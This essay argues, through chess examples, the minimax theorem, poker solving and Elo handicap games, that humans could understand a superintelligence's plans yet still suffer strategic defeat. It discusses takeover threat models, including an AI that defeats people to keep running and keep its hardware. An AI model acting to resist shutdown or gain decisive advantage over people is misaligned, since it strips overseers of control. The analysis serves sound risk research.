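# Why understanding a superintelligence's plans would not be enough to stop them

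## What the argument grants and what it denies

A chess player who loses to a strong engine can usually follow the game, but following it doesn't prevent the loss. The engine's moves are all legal, a good player can name the purpose of most of them, and the loser can often use a record of the game to find where things went wrong.

David Manheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, uses chess to ask what a superintelligence might be like, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across most kinds of thinking. Its abilities might have a limit on their complexity, as chess does. People can follow the games of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, because superhuman chess is still chess. Or its abilities might grow until nobody could understand what it was doing. Much of the fear of superintelligence comes from this second possibility, which is usually compared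 to ants being unable to understand what people do. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, holds that no such gap between minds can exist. He may be right, but people could still lose to a machine even if they could understand all of its ideas.

### Deutsch's claim

A computer that can perform a certain small set of elementary operations is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, by imitating the other computer step by step. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that all thinking is a form of computation and that human brains are universal in this sense. A brain can therefore think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human thought) can think, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity".

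Deutsch's argument about software follows the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations, which he holds can only be done by guessing and then criticising the guesses. Anything that thinks must therefore do it in fundamentally the same way, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. He calls a mind that can do this a universal explainer, meaning that it can in principle create and understand any explanation.

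In Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch responds to the contrary view, which he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees. On that view, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, people may never comprehend something beyond it that other beings can, because their hardware suits the concept and ours does not. Perhaps no amount of extra memory would help. Deutsch replies that a specialised piece of brain can only be another computer. It exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job. Someone born without the part that provides mathematical insight, or love, could have the device fitted and gain what was missing.

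Deutsch qualifies the word "any" by acknowledging that time is limited. In the interview, he notes that he and his host will presumably both be dead in a hundred years, which limits how many conversations they can have. He also mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. A child can understand the problem and could learn a method that is certain to solve it, but many instances would take people longer than the age of the universe.

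The argument from the chess example does not depend on whether Deutsch or Rees is right. Even if Deutsch is right that humans can understand any explanation, the question remains how much this would protect them against an opponent.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could be far beyond ours. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

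A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has Newton's talent, 700,000 such people would be alive there at the same time.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better. Bostrom argues by analogy because no one has observed such a mind. It would surpass people by at least as much as people surpass elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees, some of which probably have more raw computing power than we do.

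Deutsch's claim applies only to the quality form. A speed superintelligence has, by definition, the kind of thoughts that people have, and the inhabitants of the crowded planet are people, so neither would need an idea that a patient human could not follow. Even for the quality form, the claim rules out only part of what Bostrom describes. He suspects that some problems call for ideas too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use effectively, and he lists some kinds of strategic thinking among the candidates. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand those ideas, but a machine might still discover in a week what would take people a century.

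Bostrom also compares what the three forms could accomplish, separating direct from indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, explains that the forms are good at different tasks but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Direct reach is what a mind can do as it stands, and he sees no definite ordering there. Speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in sequence. A collective suits work that divides into parts or gains from many points of view. Quality would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", since it might solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice. In an example from the reading-group notes, a person running at ten times normal speed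 would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

On this reading, Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than one might expect. Deutsch's claim is about indirect reach, meaning what human brains could achieve with any tools they might build, however long it took, and Bostrom mostly agrees with it. The outcome of a conflict depends on direct reach, because the conflict ends at some point and abilities that one side would have acquired later cannot affect the result. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could produce the others sooner than people could produce any of them starting from today.

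He calls the outcome that worries him a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that how large a lead this takes depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. A strategic defeat, the lasting loss of one side's ability to stop an opponent from getting what it wants, would take much less power. The amount depends on what the opponent wants. An AI that wanted only to keep running and keep its hardware could defeat people on that matter without ruling them.

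### Five things that "we could understand it" can mean

Somebody who says that people could understand a machine's plans may mean any of five things. Chess has a clear case of each.

They may mean that people could understand the plan in principle, given unlimited time, memory and teaching. Deutsch observes that every chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, but that the tree is far too big to search exhaustively. With unlimited time and paper, a beginner who knew the rules could follow every branch from the starting position to its end and work out the best first move. This requires no concept that the beginner lacks, but no human could finish it in practice.

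They may mean that people could understand the plan after the event. In New York in 1956, the thirteen-year-old Bobby Fischer, playing Black against Donald Byrne, offered his queen on move 17. Byrne took it. Fischer collected a rook, two bishops and a pawn in return and gave checkmate on move 41. An ordinary club player can now see from the published notes why the sacrifice worked, but that explanation came too late to help Byrne. A harder case is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Manheim is unsure whether that move is beyond expert understanding or belongs to a new style that people can learn by rethinking the game.

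A third possibility is that people would understand the plan while it is happening. In Moscow in 1925, Carlos Torre gave up his queen against the former world champion Emanuel Lasker, then repeatedly checked him with a rook and a bishop working together. The rook captured two pawns, a bishop and finally Lasker's queen. The mechanism is simple, and Lasker must have understood it after the second check, but he had only one legal reply to each check.

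Or people might understand the plan in advance, as a chess player can in the Lucena position. White has a rook and a pawn one step from promotion, with the white king in front of the pawn. Black has only a rook and a king too far away to interfere. White wins by bringing the rook to the fourth rank, where it can later shield the king from checks. Black loses even when able to recite the whole method before White begins.

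Finally, people might understand the plan well enough to counter it. The Philidor position also has a rook and a pawn against a rook, but the pawn is further back and the defending king stands in its path. Black keeps the rook on the third rank from Black's side to stop the white king from advancing. When the pawn moves up to that rank, Black's rook moves to the far end of the board and gives check from behind, where the white king can no longer hide. Knowing this method lets a defender draw a game they may well lose otherwise.

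Deutsch's claim implies that people could in principle understand a superintelligence's plan, and that they would probably understand it afterward if someone survived with the records and the time to study them. Understanding it in time to respond usefully requires people to work it out quickly enough and to be in a position where a useful response exists. In chess, Black may know the Lucena and Philidor rook endings equally well, but Black loses the first and draws the second because of where the pieces stand, and deeper study would not change either result.

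### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. Whether a side suffers strategic defeat depends on what it can do in the time it has.
2. The ability to understand any plan in principle does not settle how fast a side thinks and acts, how many minds it has, how well they coordinate, or how thoroughly it carries out what it decides.
3. An AI, or a large group of AI systems, could lead humanity in these respects.
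4. So an AI could inflict a strategic defeat on humanity with plans that people are able to understand.

The conclusion holds only if the superintelligence's lead in intelligence is big enough. People start with control of the land, the power stations and the armies, so a superintelligence may still lose, as a stronger chess player may when starting without a queen. How large a lead would offset a given handicap has to be measured.

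The argument doesn't need a sudden leap in the machine's abilities, unlike a better-known argument about runaway growth in intelligence. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, presents Bostrom's book as arguing that such growth is both dangerous and inevitable, then lays out the premises and disputes them. A critic could refute those premises without refuting any of the four lines above. A commenter called Liso used chess to show that an advantage can be decisive without being rapid or surprising, in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group on the book. If a grandmaster played an AI at one move a year, the human would lose material and ground step by step, as everyone expected. Liso adds "at least if we won't break the rules", which is a large proviso because chess rules forbid a grandmaster to switch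 the opponent off, while people in a real conflict may try to, and the machine would be equally free of the rules.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest recent statement of premise 3. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A system could meet this definition without having any idea that the experts could not follow. Most of the advantages that the report lists for digital minds don't require such ideas either: faster input and output, faster processing, a larger working memory, exact copies that keep everything the original has learned, and direct sharing of experience among the copies. All of these grow with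 computing power, in ways that biological brains cannot match. (Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a similar case based on numbers alone.) The report also insists that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation would limit it too. For example, it could no more search the full game tree of chess than people can. These limits are compatible with premise 3, which requires only that a superintelligence be ahead of people.

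Critics disagree with the argument at different points. Rees would object to the concession that comes before it, and would think the danger possibly greater. Hardly anyone denies premise 1 outright, though anyone who concludes from universality alone that people are safe is in effect denying it. A follower of Deutsch could challenge premise 2 by saying that universal explainers can also work out how to become faster and better organised. They can, given unlimited time, but premise 1 is about limited time, and within a limit premise 2 looks hard to dispute.

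Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3. Deutsch rejects it because he thinks people can speed up their own thinking with whatever technology speeds up the machine's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on the same post as Liso, accepted that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He estimated that even if a billion-dollar project became ten thousand times more productive, it would have only a modest share of the world's output, and he thought a rich AI firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He disagrees about how large and sudden the lead would be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and describe AI as a "normal technology", whose effects would be profound but no larger than those of the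 internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues mention this view as a plausible alternative to their own.

Another group of critics doubts that present methods lead to minds. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares much of Deutsch's outlook, argues that scaling up language models improves pattern recognition without producing explanatory universality, and that a real AGI would be a person. Premise 3 could still hold if all of this were true, because it is about performance. On Deutsch's account, a chess engine isn't a universal explainer either, and its narrowness is how it plays chess. Genewein and colleagues list tasks that AI systems have already completed quickly and successfully, whatever one calls that activity. These include moving a 500,000-line program from one programming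 language to another in under two weeks and constructing a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

These critics must also show that winning a conflict takes a creativity that such systems lack. Deutsch argues that the more someone's creativity runs in a "monomaniacal channel", the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is prehistory, when, on his reading, cultures that crushed every new idea barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years. That is some reason to expect a single-minded machine to do badly in a long struggle full of surprises, but a weak reason to expect it to do badly in a short one, where it may meet few difficulties it has not prepared for.

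### Ability and motive

The four lines don't cover what an AI would want, so someone can accept them all and still think a hostile AI improbable. Deutsch's optimism rests largely on what he expects AGIs to want. He says they could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and expects some to be criminals and enemies of civilisation. But he sees no reason why an AGI that grew up among decent citizens, with full rights and a share in their culture, would in general turn out that way. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he later replied to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing motivations. If that is right, nobody can infer a mind's aims from its abilities. Deutsch again uses chess as his example, saying that an AGI could learn to win but could also decide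 in the middle of a game to play the most interesting continuation instead.

Ability still matters on his view, because he grants that there will be some enemies. He would deal with them much as societies deal with human offenders. A court could fine a criminal AGI and so cut its access to physical resources. The AGI could not easily escape by copying itself, since each running copy would need a share of its hardware. Human courts manage this with human criminals, who think at the same speed as the police and are usually fewer. Premise 3 casts doubt on whether they could manage it with an opponent that was faster and more numerous than the police.

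## Why knowing a strategy need not let you beat it

A defender can know an opponent's whole strategy, understand why it works, and still gain nothing from the knowledge. The mathematician John von Neumann proved this in 1928 for conflicts between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Under his minimax theorem, each side can secure a certain average result even if the opponent knows its strategy.

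### An attacker who announces the plan

Suppose an attacker and a defender play a game in rounds. In each round, the attacker picks a row of the table below and the defender picks a column, neither seeing the other's choice. The number where the row and column meet is what the attacker wins and the defender loses, so a negative number is a win for the defender.

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
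| **Top row** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom row** | −2 | 1 |

In *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, Daskalakis, Cai and Panigrahi (2010) use these numbers to describe an election. The rows and columns are campaign themes, and each point is a million voters.

An attacker who always played the top row would soon be losing a point a round, because the defender would notice and stay on the right. Always playing the bottom row would cost two points a round. The attacker does better by choosing at random. Let x be the chance of playing the top row, which leaves 1 − x for the bottom row. Against the left column the attacker then averages 3x − 2(1 − x), or 5x − 2. Against the right column the average is −x + (1 − x), or 1 − 2x. Raising x helps against the left column and hurts against the right, so the attacker's worst case is best where the two averages are equal, at x = 3/7. With chances of 3/7 for the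 top row and 4/7 for the bottom, the attacker averages:

- against the left column, 3/7 × 3 + 4/7 × (−2) = 9/7 − 8/7 = 1/7
- against the right column, 3/7 × (−1) + 4/7 × 1 = −3/7 + 4/7 = 1/7

The defender loses an average of 1/7 of a point a round with either column, so switching between them doesn't help. The attacker can therefore announce these chances before the first round without lowering its average gain. Announcing even chances would lower that gain to 0, because the defender's average loss would be 1/2 in the left column and 0 in the right column, and the defender would always choose the right column.

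The defender has a best mix too, which is to play left with chance 2/7 and right with chance 5/7. The attacker then averages 6/7 − 5/7 = 1/7 with the top row and −4/7 + 5/7 = 1/7 with the bottom. So the attacker can make sure of winning at least 1/7, and the defender can make sure of losing no more. Game theorists call this figure the value of the game. Von Neumann proved that every two-sided game of this kind has one, provided that each side has a finite list of moves. In symbols,

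max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = V

where A is the table, x and y are the chances that the attacker and the defender give to their moves, xᵀAy is the attacker's average winnings, and V is the value. On the left, the attacker commits to a mix and the defender replies as well as possible. On the right, the defender commits and the attacker replies.

Without random choice, the side that commits openly does worse. An attacker who had to announce a single move could secure only −1, while a defender who had to announce one would concede 1. Random mixing closes that gap completely. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* restates the theorem to say that if the attacker can earn at least V against each defending strategy by choosing a counter to it, then the attacker also has one strategy that earns at least V against all of them, and can use it without studying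 the defender.

An edge of 1/7 is small, and it is only an average. Against a defender who stays on the right, the attacker wins four rounds in seven, so a single-round conflict would be close to a coin toss. After a hundred rounds, the attacker would be ahead about nine times in ten.

### Plans that depend on secrecy

The announced mix doesn't tell the defender what the next move will be. Suppose a spy reports each of the attacker's choices in advance. The defender can then answer the top row with the right column and the bottom row with the left. If the attacker kept to the announced chances, it would average 3/7 × (−1) + 4/7 × (−2) = −11/7 a round, and the defender's small steady loss would become a large gain. If the attacker learned of the leak, its best option would be to play the top row every time and lose one point a round.

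Understanding a plan can let you defeat it if, like an ambush, it works only while you don't know the details. *Game Theory, Alive* describes a game in which a submarine lies across two neighbouring squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber who cannot see it drops one bomb. The submarine's captain picks at random among the eight pairs of neighbouring squares that leave out the centre. Each outer square belongs to two of those pairs, so a bomb there hits one time in four, and a bomb on the centre always misses. Even a bomber who knows this policy cannot do better than one in four unless they also know which two squares the submarine is in, in which case they can hit it every time.

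Using such knowledge can also reveal it to an opponent. In another of the book's games, a fair coin decides which of two payoff tables applies, and one player learns the result but must then move first, where the opponent can see the move. If the informed player picks the better row each time, the opponent can work out the coin from the choice, and the informed player averages 3 instead of the 5 they would average by ignoring the coin. The Allies faced a similar problem in the Second World War after their codebreakers broke the German Enigma cipher, because acting on a decoded message might have led the Germans to change the cipher.

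### When the position favours the defender

The theorem protects defenders as well. If the 3 in the table were a 1, the value would fall from 1/7 to −1/5. A defender who then played left with probability 2/5 and right with probability 3/5 would gain an average of 1/5 a round from any attacker, however intelligent. A careful child can hold a superintelligence to a draw at noughts and crosses. Researchers at the University of Alberta, led by Jonathan Schaeffer, solved the much harder game of checkers in 2007 and found that it is also a draw if both sides play perfectly.

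This limits what superior intelligence can achieve, and it might help people, since they start with far more resources. But the value of a game is what perfect play would secure, and a side can hold a winning position without knowing how to win. In the board game Hex, two players take turns colouring hexagons, each trying to connect their own two opposite edges of the board. The mathematician John Nash proved that one player must always succeed and that the first player can force a win. Suppose the second player had a winning method. The first player could colour any hexagon and then follow that method, since an extra hexagon never does harm. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't identify any good moves, and when *Game Theory, Alive* appeared, nobody knew a winning strategy for the usual 11-by-11 board.

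A follower of Deutsch could object that real conflicts have no fixed table, because people can invent new moves. If the defender in the original game found a third column that held the attacker to 0 in both rows, the value would drop from 1/7 to 0. Inventing such a move is probably the best use a losing side can make of its understanding. But the attacker can invent moves too, and a new row worth 1 against both original columns would raise the value to 1. Being able to invent moves in principle doesn't determine which side will find useful ones first.

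The theorem also covers only conflicts in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed. People and an AI might both prefer some bargain to a fight, and then knowing what the other wants could help both sides a great deal.

### Cepheus

Real games are much larger than a table with four numbers, but computers have found near-perfect strategies for some of them. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, reported one for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so good play has to be partly random. Someone who bet only with strong hands would reveal them by betting. The team's program, Cepheus, computed its strategy by playing against itself repeatedly, each time shifting towards the actions that would have done better.

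The team called the game "essentially" solved because the strategy is so close to perfect that no one could notice the difference. In the University of Alberta (2015) announcement, Bowling describes an opponent who plays the most damaging counter-strategy possible, without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After some 61 million hands, this opponent still could not be confident of being ahead.

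The University of Alberta poker site offers the paper and the program code for free, and the team also let the public look up how Cepheus would play particular hands. A reader can learn how often it bluffs in a given situation but not whether it is bluffing now, and it bluffs often enough that neither calling nor folding pays. Studying the strategy helps a weak player lose less, but even someone who understood it perfectly would make no noticeable profit. Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has a substantial advantage, but the two players take turns dealing, so someone who copied Cepheus exactly would break even against it on average.

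### A threat with no adequate answer

In chess, both players see the whole board, yet one player can make a threat that the other sees at once and cannot stop. A simple example is a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at the same time.

Suppose a white knight attacks both of Black's rooks. Black can sometimes respond by capturing the knight, moving one rook to where it protects the other, or making a bigger threat elsewhere. If the position allows no such response, Black can move only one rook to safety, and the knight takes the other. A rook is usually counted as worth five pawns, so Black loses five pawns' worth of material whichever rook moves. A beginner can see all of this as soon as the knight lands.

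The fork works because White chooses a target after Black has replied. If White had to write down a target in secret before Black moved, Black could save the targeted rook half the time, and White would win an average of 2.5 points. In a real game, White sees which rook has moved and takes the other, so White wins five points every time. A fork of the king and queen is worse for Black, because the rules require Black to deal with the attack on the king first.

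If Black had seen the fork two moves earlier, Black could probably have saved the rook by putting one of the rooks on a different square or guarding the square where the knight was going to land. But to see the fork that early, Black would have had to find it among many possible continuations while the knight was still somewhere else.

### Finding an idea and checking it

Finding an idea can be far harder than checking it once someone has pointed it out. For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and anyone can confirm in under a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone given only 8,051 who tried dividing it by each prime in order, starting with 2, would reach 83 on the twenty-third division.

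The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two ten-digit primes by hand takes a hundred small multiplications and some addition. Recovering them from their product by trying each prime in turn could take hundreds of millions of divisions. A good idea can make the search much shorter. For example, anyone who notices that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can immediately factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This trick is easy to miss, even though it is easy to follow once someone has explained it.

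Mathematics had two cases in 2026. The first involved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939. It is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another set of polynomial formulas must reverse the map. In July, Levant Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions for which this is false. The announcement was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Fortune (2026) reports that the result came out on a Sunday afternoon and that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

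The invariant subspace problem is even more relevant to the argument, because its solution is a chain of reasoning that people had to read and follow. A linear operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with finitely many dimensions, over the complex numbers, every such rule has at least one line whose points stay on it. Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds there, with every bounded operator (one that never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor) keeping some closed subspace within itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

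Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the problem's history. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that the answer is yes for compact operators, an important class, and in 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended their result. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators on a more general kind of space for which the answer is no. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes for Hilbert space. Within days someone found a gap in the proof, and they withdrew the paper.

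On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude proving that the answer is no. The paper describes an operator that maps no such part of the space into itself. Claude built it as the limit of a sequence of operators. Each one extends a simpler operator on a finite-dimensional space, and these spaces get larger along the sequence. The proof assumes that the operator maps some such part of the space into itself and derives a contradiction.

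Human readers soon understood the argument. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and by December 6 the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation. Computers can also check a version of the argument line by line. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of that version, which three separate proof checkers accepted. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert space and not the more general kind of space.

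This result supports Deutsch's view, since a machine had an idea that people had lacked and specialists understood it within days. But the specialists had missed it for decades, with no opponent hurrying them. Comparing them with Claude is a little unfair, because while working on the proof Claude had read a construction from a related result that OpenAI produced in October, and it changed how the construction's blocks fit together. Some of the specialists had also been trying to prove the opposite answer. In a conflict, people could likewise be looking in the wrong direction, and an opponent would have no reason to publish a plan they had missed.

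Checking isn't always quick, either. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper arguing that the answer for Hilbert space was yes, and more than three years later other mathematicians had still not accepted it. A plan against an opponent is especially laborious to check, because it has to work against every reply. Suppose each side has ten sensible moves at every turn and the attacker's plan runs for three turns. A defender who has been told the plan must follow 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 lines of play to confirm that it works, one for each series of replies. A defender who has to discover the plan by exhaustive search may have to follow a million, since the attacker's moves are also unknown. For a plan of ten turns, the figures are ten billion and a hundred billion billion. Checking still takes far less work than finding, which could help defenders who have their own machines, but it can be beyond an unaided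 person.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A defender who cannot predict an opponent's next move may still have a good idea of who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to predict either player's move in a given position, he would guess the move he himself thought best, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change which moves he predicts, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will win.

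Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves, because they knew what kind of position it was designed to reach. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why a weaker player could not predict every move. Anyone who could would be able to make the same moves in their own games, and so would play at least as well as Deep Blue. Many moves can still be obvious, as Lasker's forced replies to Torre's checks were.

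The attacker in the table is unpredictable because its moves are random. A stronger chess player can be unpredictable without playing at random, because the moves follow from the position but the weaker player cannot calculate them in time.

People who fear a superintelligence are often challenged to explain exactly how it would win. If they could name every step, they would be as good at strategy as the machine, so their failure to do so is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger. The prediction that Kasparov will win at chess rests on his past results, on knowing that he wants to win, and on a starting position that gives him a fair chance. Nobody would predict that he would win at noughts and crosses, or with only his king against a queen and two rooks. A forecast about an AI needs the same kinds of support, including some measure of how large a handicap a given lead in skill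 can overcome. Chess players have such a measure from their ratings and from games played at odds.

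## What people's games against chess engines show

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, and people still play them. These games show whether people can learn a superhuman player's ideas, and how much extra material or time they need to make up for the program's greater skill.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to champions

AlphaZero was trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first posted in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero used but human players apparently did not. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles.

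AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected, then searched for a weighted sum of those numbers that was higher at every step of the preferred line than in the rejected ones. They kept the sum simple, with most of the weights at zero. They called such a sum a concept, meaning roughly a feature of the position that AlphaZero plays to bring about.

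Many of the candidates might have been familiar already, or useful in only one position, so the team applied two filters. The first kept a candidate only if training an earlier version of AlphaZero on some examples of it made that version better at unseen examples. Before this training, the earlier version rarely chose the same move as the finished one in the example positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed a further 27.1%, which the team could describe about as well using patterns from human games as using patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

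The grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's intended continuations, but with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles built on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
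| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The sample was very small, and no comparison group studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and accept that the lessons may partly have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general.

One puzzle gives an example of such a move. A grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Because of that weakness, White could profitably give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a sacrifice that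 would otherwise lose.

A strong player can follow all of this, which fits Deutsch's view. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the team chose concepts it had already taught to another network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* also gives some reason for caution. It studied a different grandmaster-strength network and found that the early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50–65%. People may still be able to learn concepts that are hard to find in a network, but somebody has to find those concepts before anyone can teach them.

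Even if people could learn every one of AlphaZero's concepts, they would not play as well as AlphaZero. They would still have to notice when a concept applied and check it against the opponent's replies before their time ran out. After their lessons, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles on ideas they had just studied, even without an opponent, and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Chess programs also get part of their strength from plain calculation, which the study didn't try to teach.

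### The Elo formula

Chess players measure strength with a number called an Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Each 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

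| Rating difference | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 76% | 24% |
| 400 | 91% | 9% |
| 600 | 97% | 3% |
| 800 | 99% | 1% |

When two players' ratings differ by 600 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(600/400)), or about 3%. That could mean three wins in a hundred games, or six draws and no wins. ChessBase's *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (2026) includes an upset at a team Olympiad in which a player lost a winning material advantage, and then the game, to an opponent rated almost 600 points lower.

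The formula can also convert a score into a rating. A player who scores a fraction S against opponents with a known average rating R has a performance rating of R + 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)). This is the usual way to express how well an engine does after giving up a piece.

Nobody expects a person to win a match against a leading chess engine when both sides start with equal material. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives Elo ratings of about 3549 for the engine Stockfish 14 and 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. By the Elo formula, Carlsen should score a little under 2% of the points against Stockfish, though the formula is crude for such large rating gaps.

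### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 titotal asked how much extra material an ordinary player would need to beat Stockfish. He put his rating at about 1100, which gives him a one in 1.3 million chance of winning from the normal starting position. He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played against the engine at its full strength.

He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and two of the first four when it played without its two bishops. When it was missing a rook, he lost about twenty games before he drew one, and played about thirty more before he won. He lost every game in which it was missing only a knight.

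He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, he would have 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. A rook starts in the corner and often comes into play late, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

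titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's fight against an AGI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster. Miles's conclusion was that nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent, whatever the details. But the same reasoning would show that Stockfish must beat titotal without its queen, and it didn't. For any lead in skill, titotal argues, some handicap is too large to overcome.

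Extra material is worth more to a better player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to someone just below grandmaster level, perhaps 600 to a good club player, and 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to his father despite having an extra queen. As an adult, he could beat a far stronger opponent with the same advantage because he had learned how to use it.

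### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish was a poor test of how much a handicap can protect a player. It looks for the move that works best against perfect replies, but when it is far behind, every move loses to them. It therefore does little to favor the move that a person is most likely to answer badly. People had done well against such engines before. The *'AI chess' directory* lists a 2020 report that grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, another leading engine, 5–1 when he was given an extra knight.

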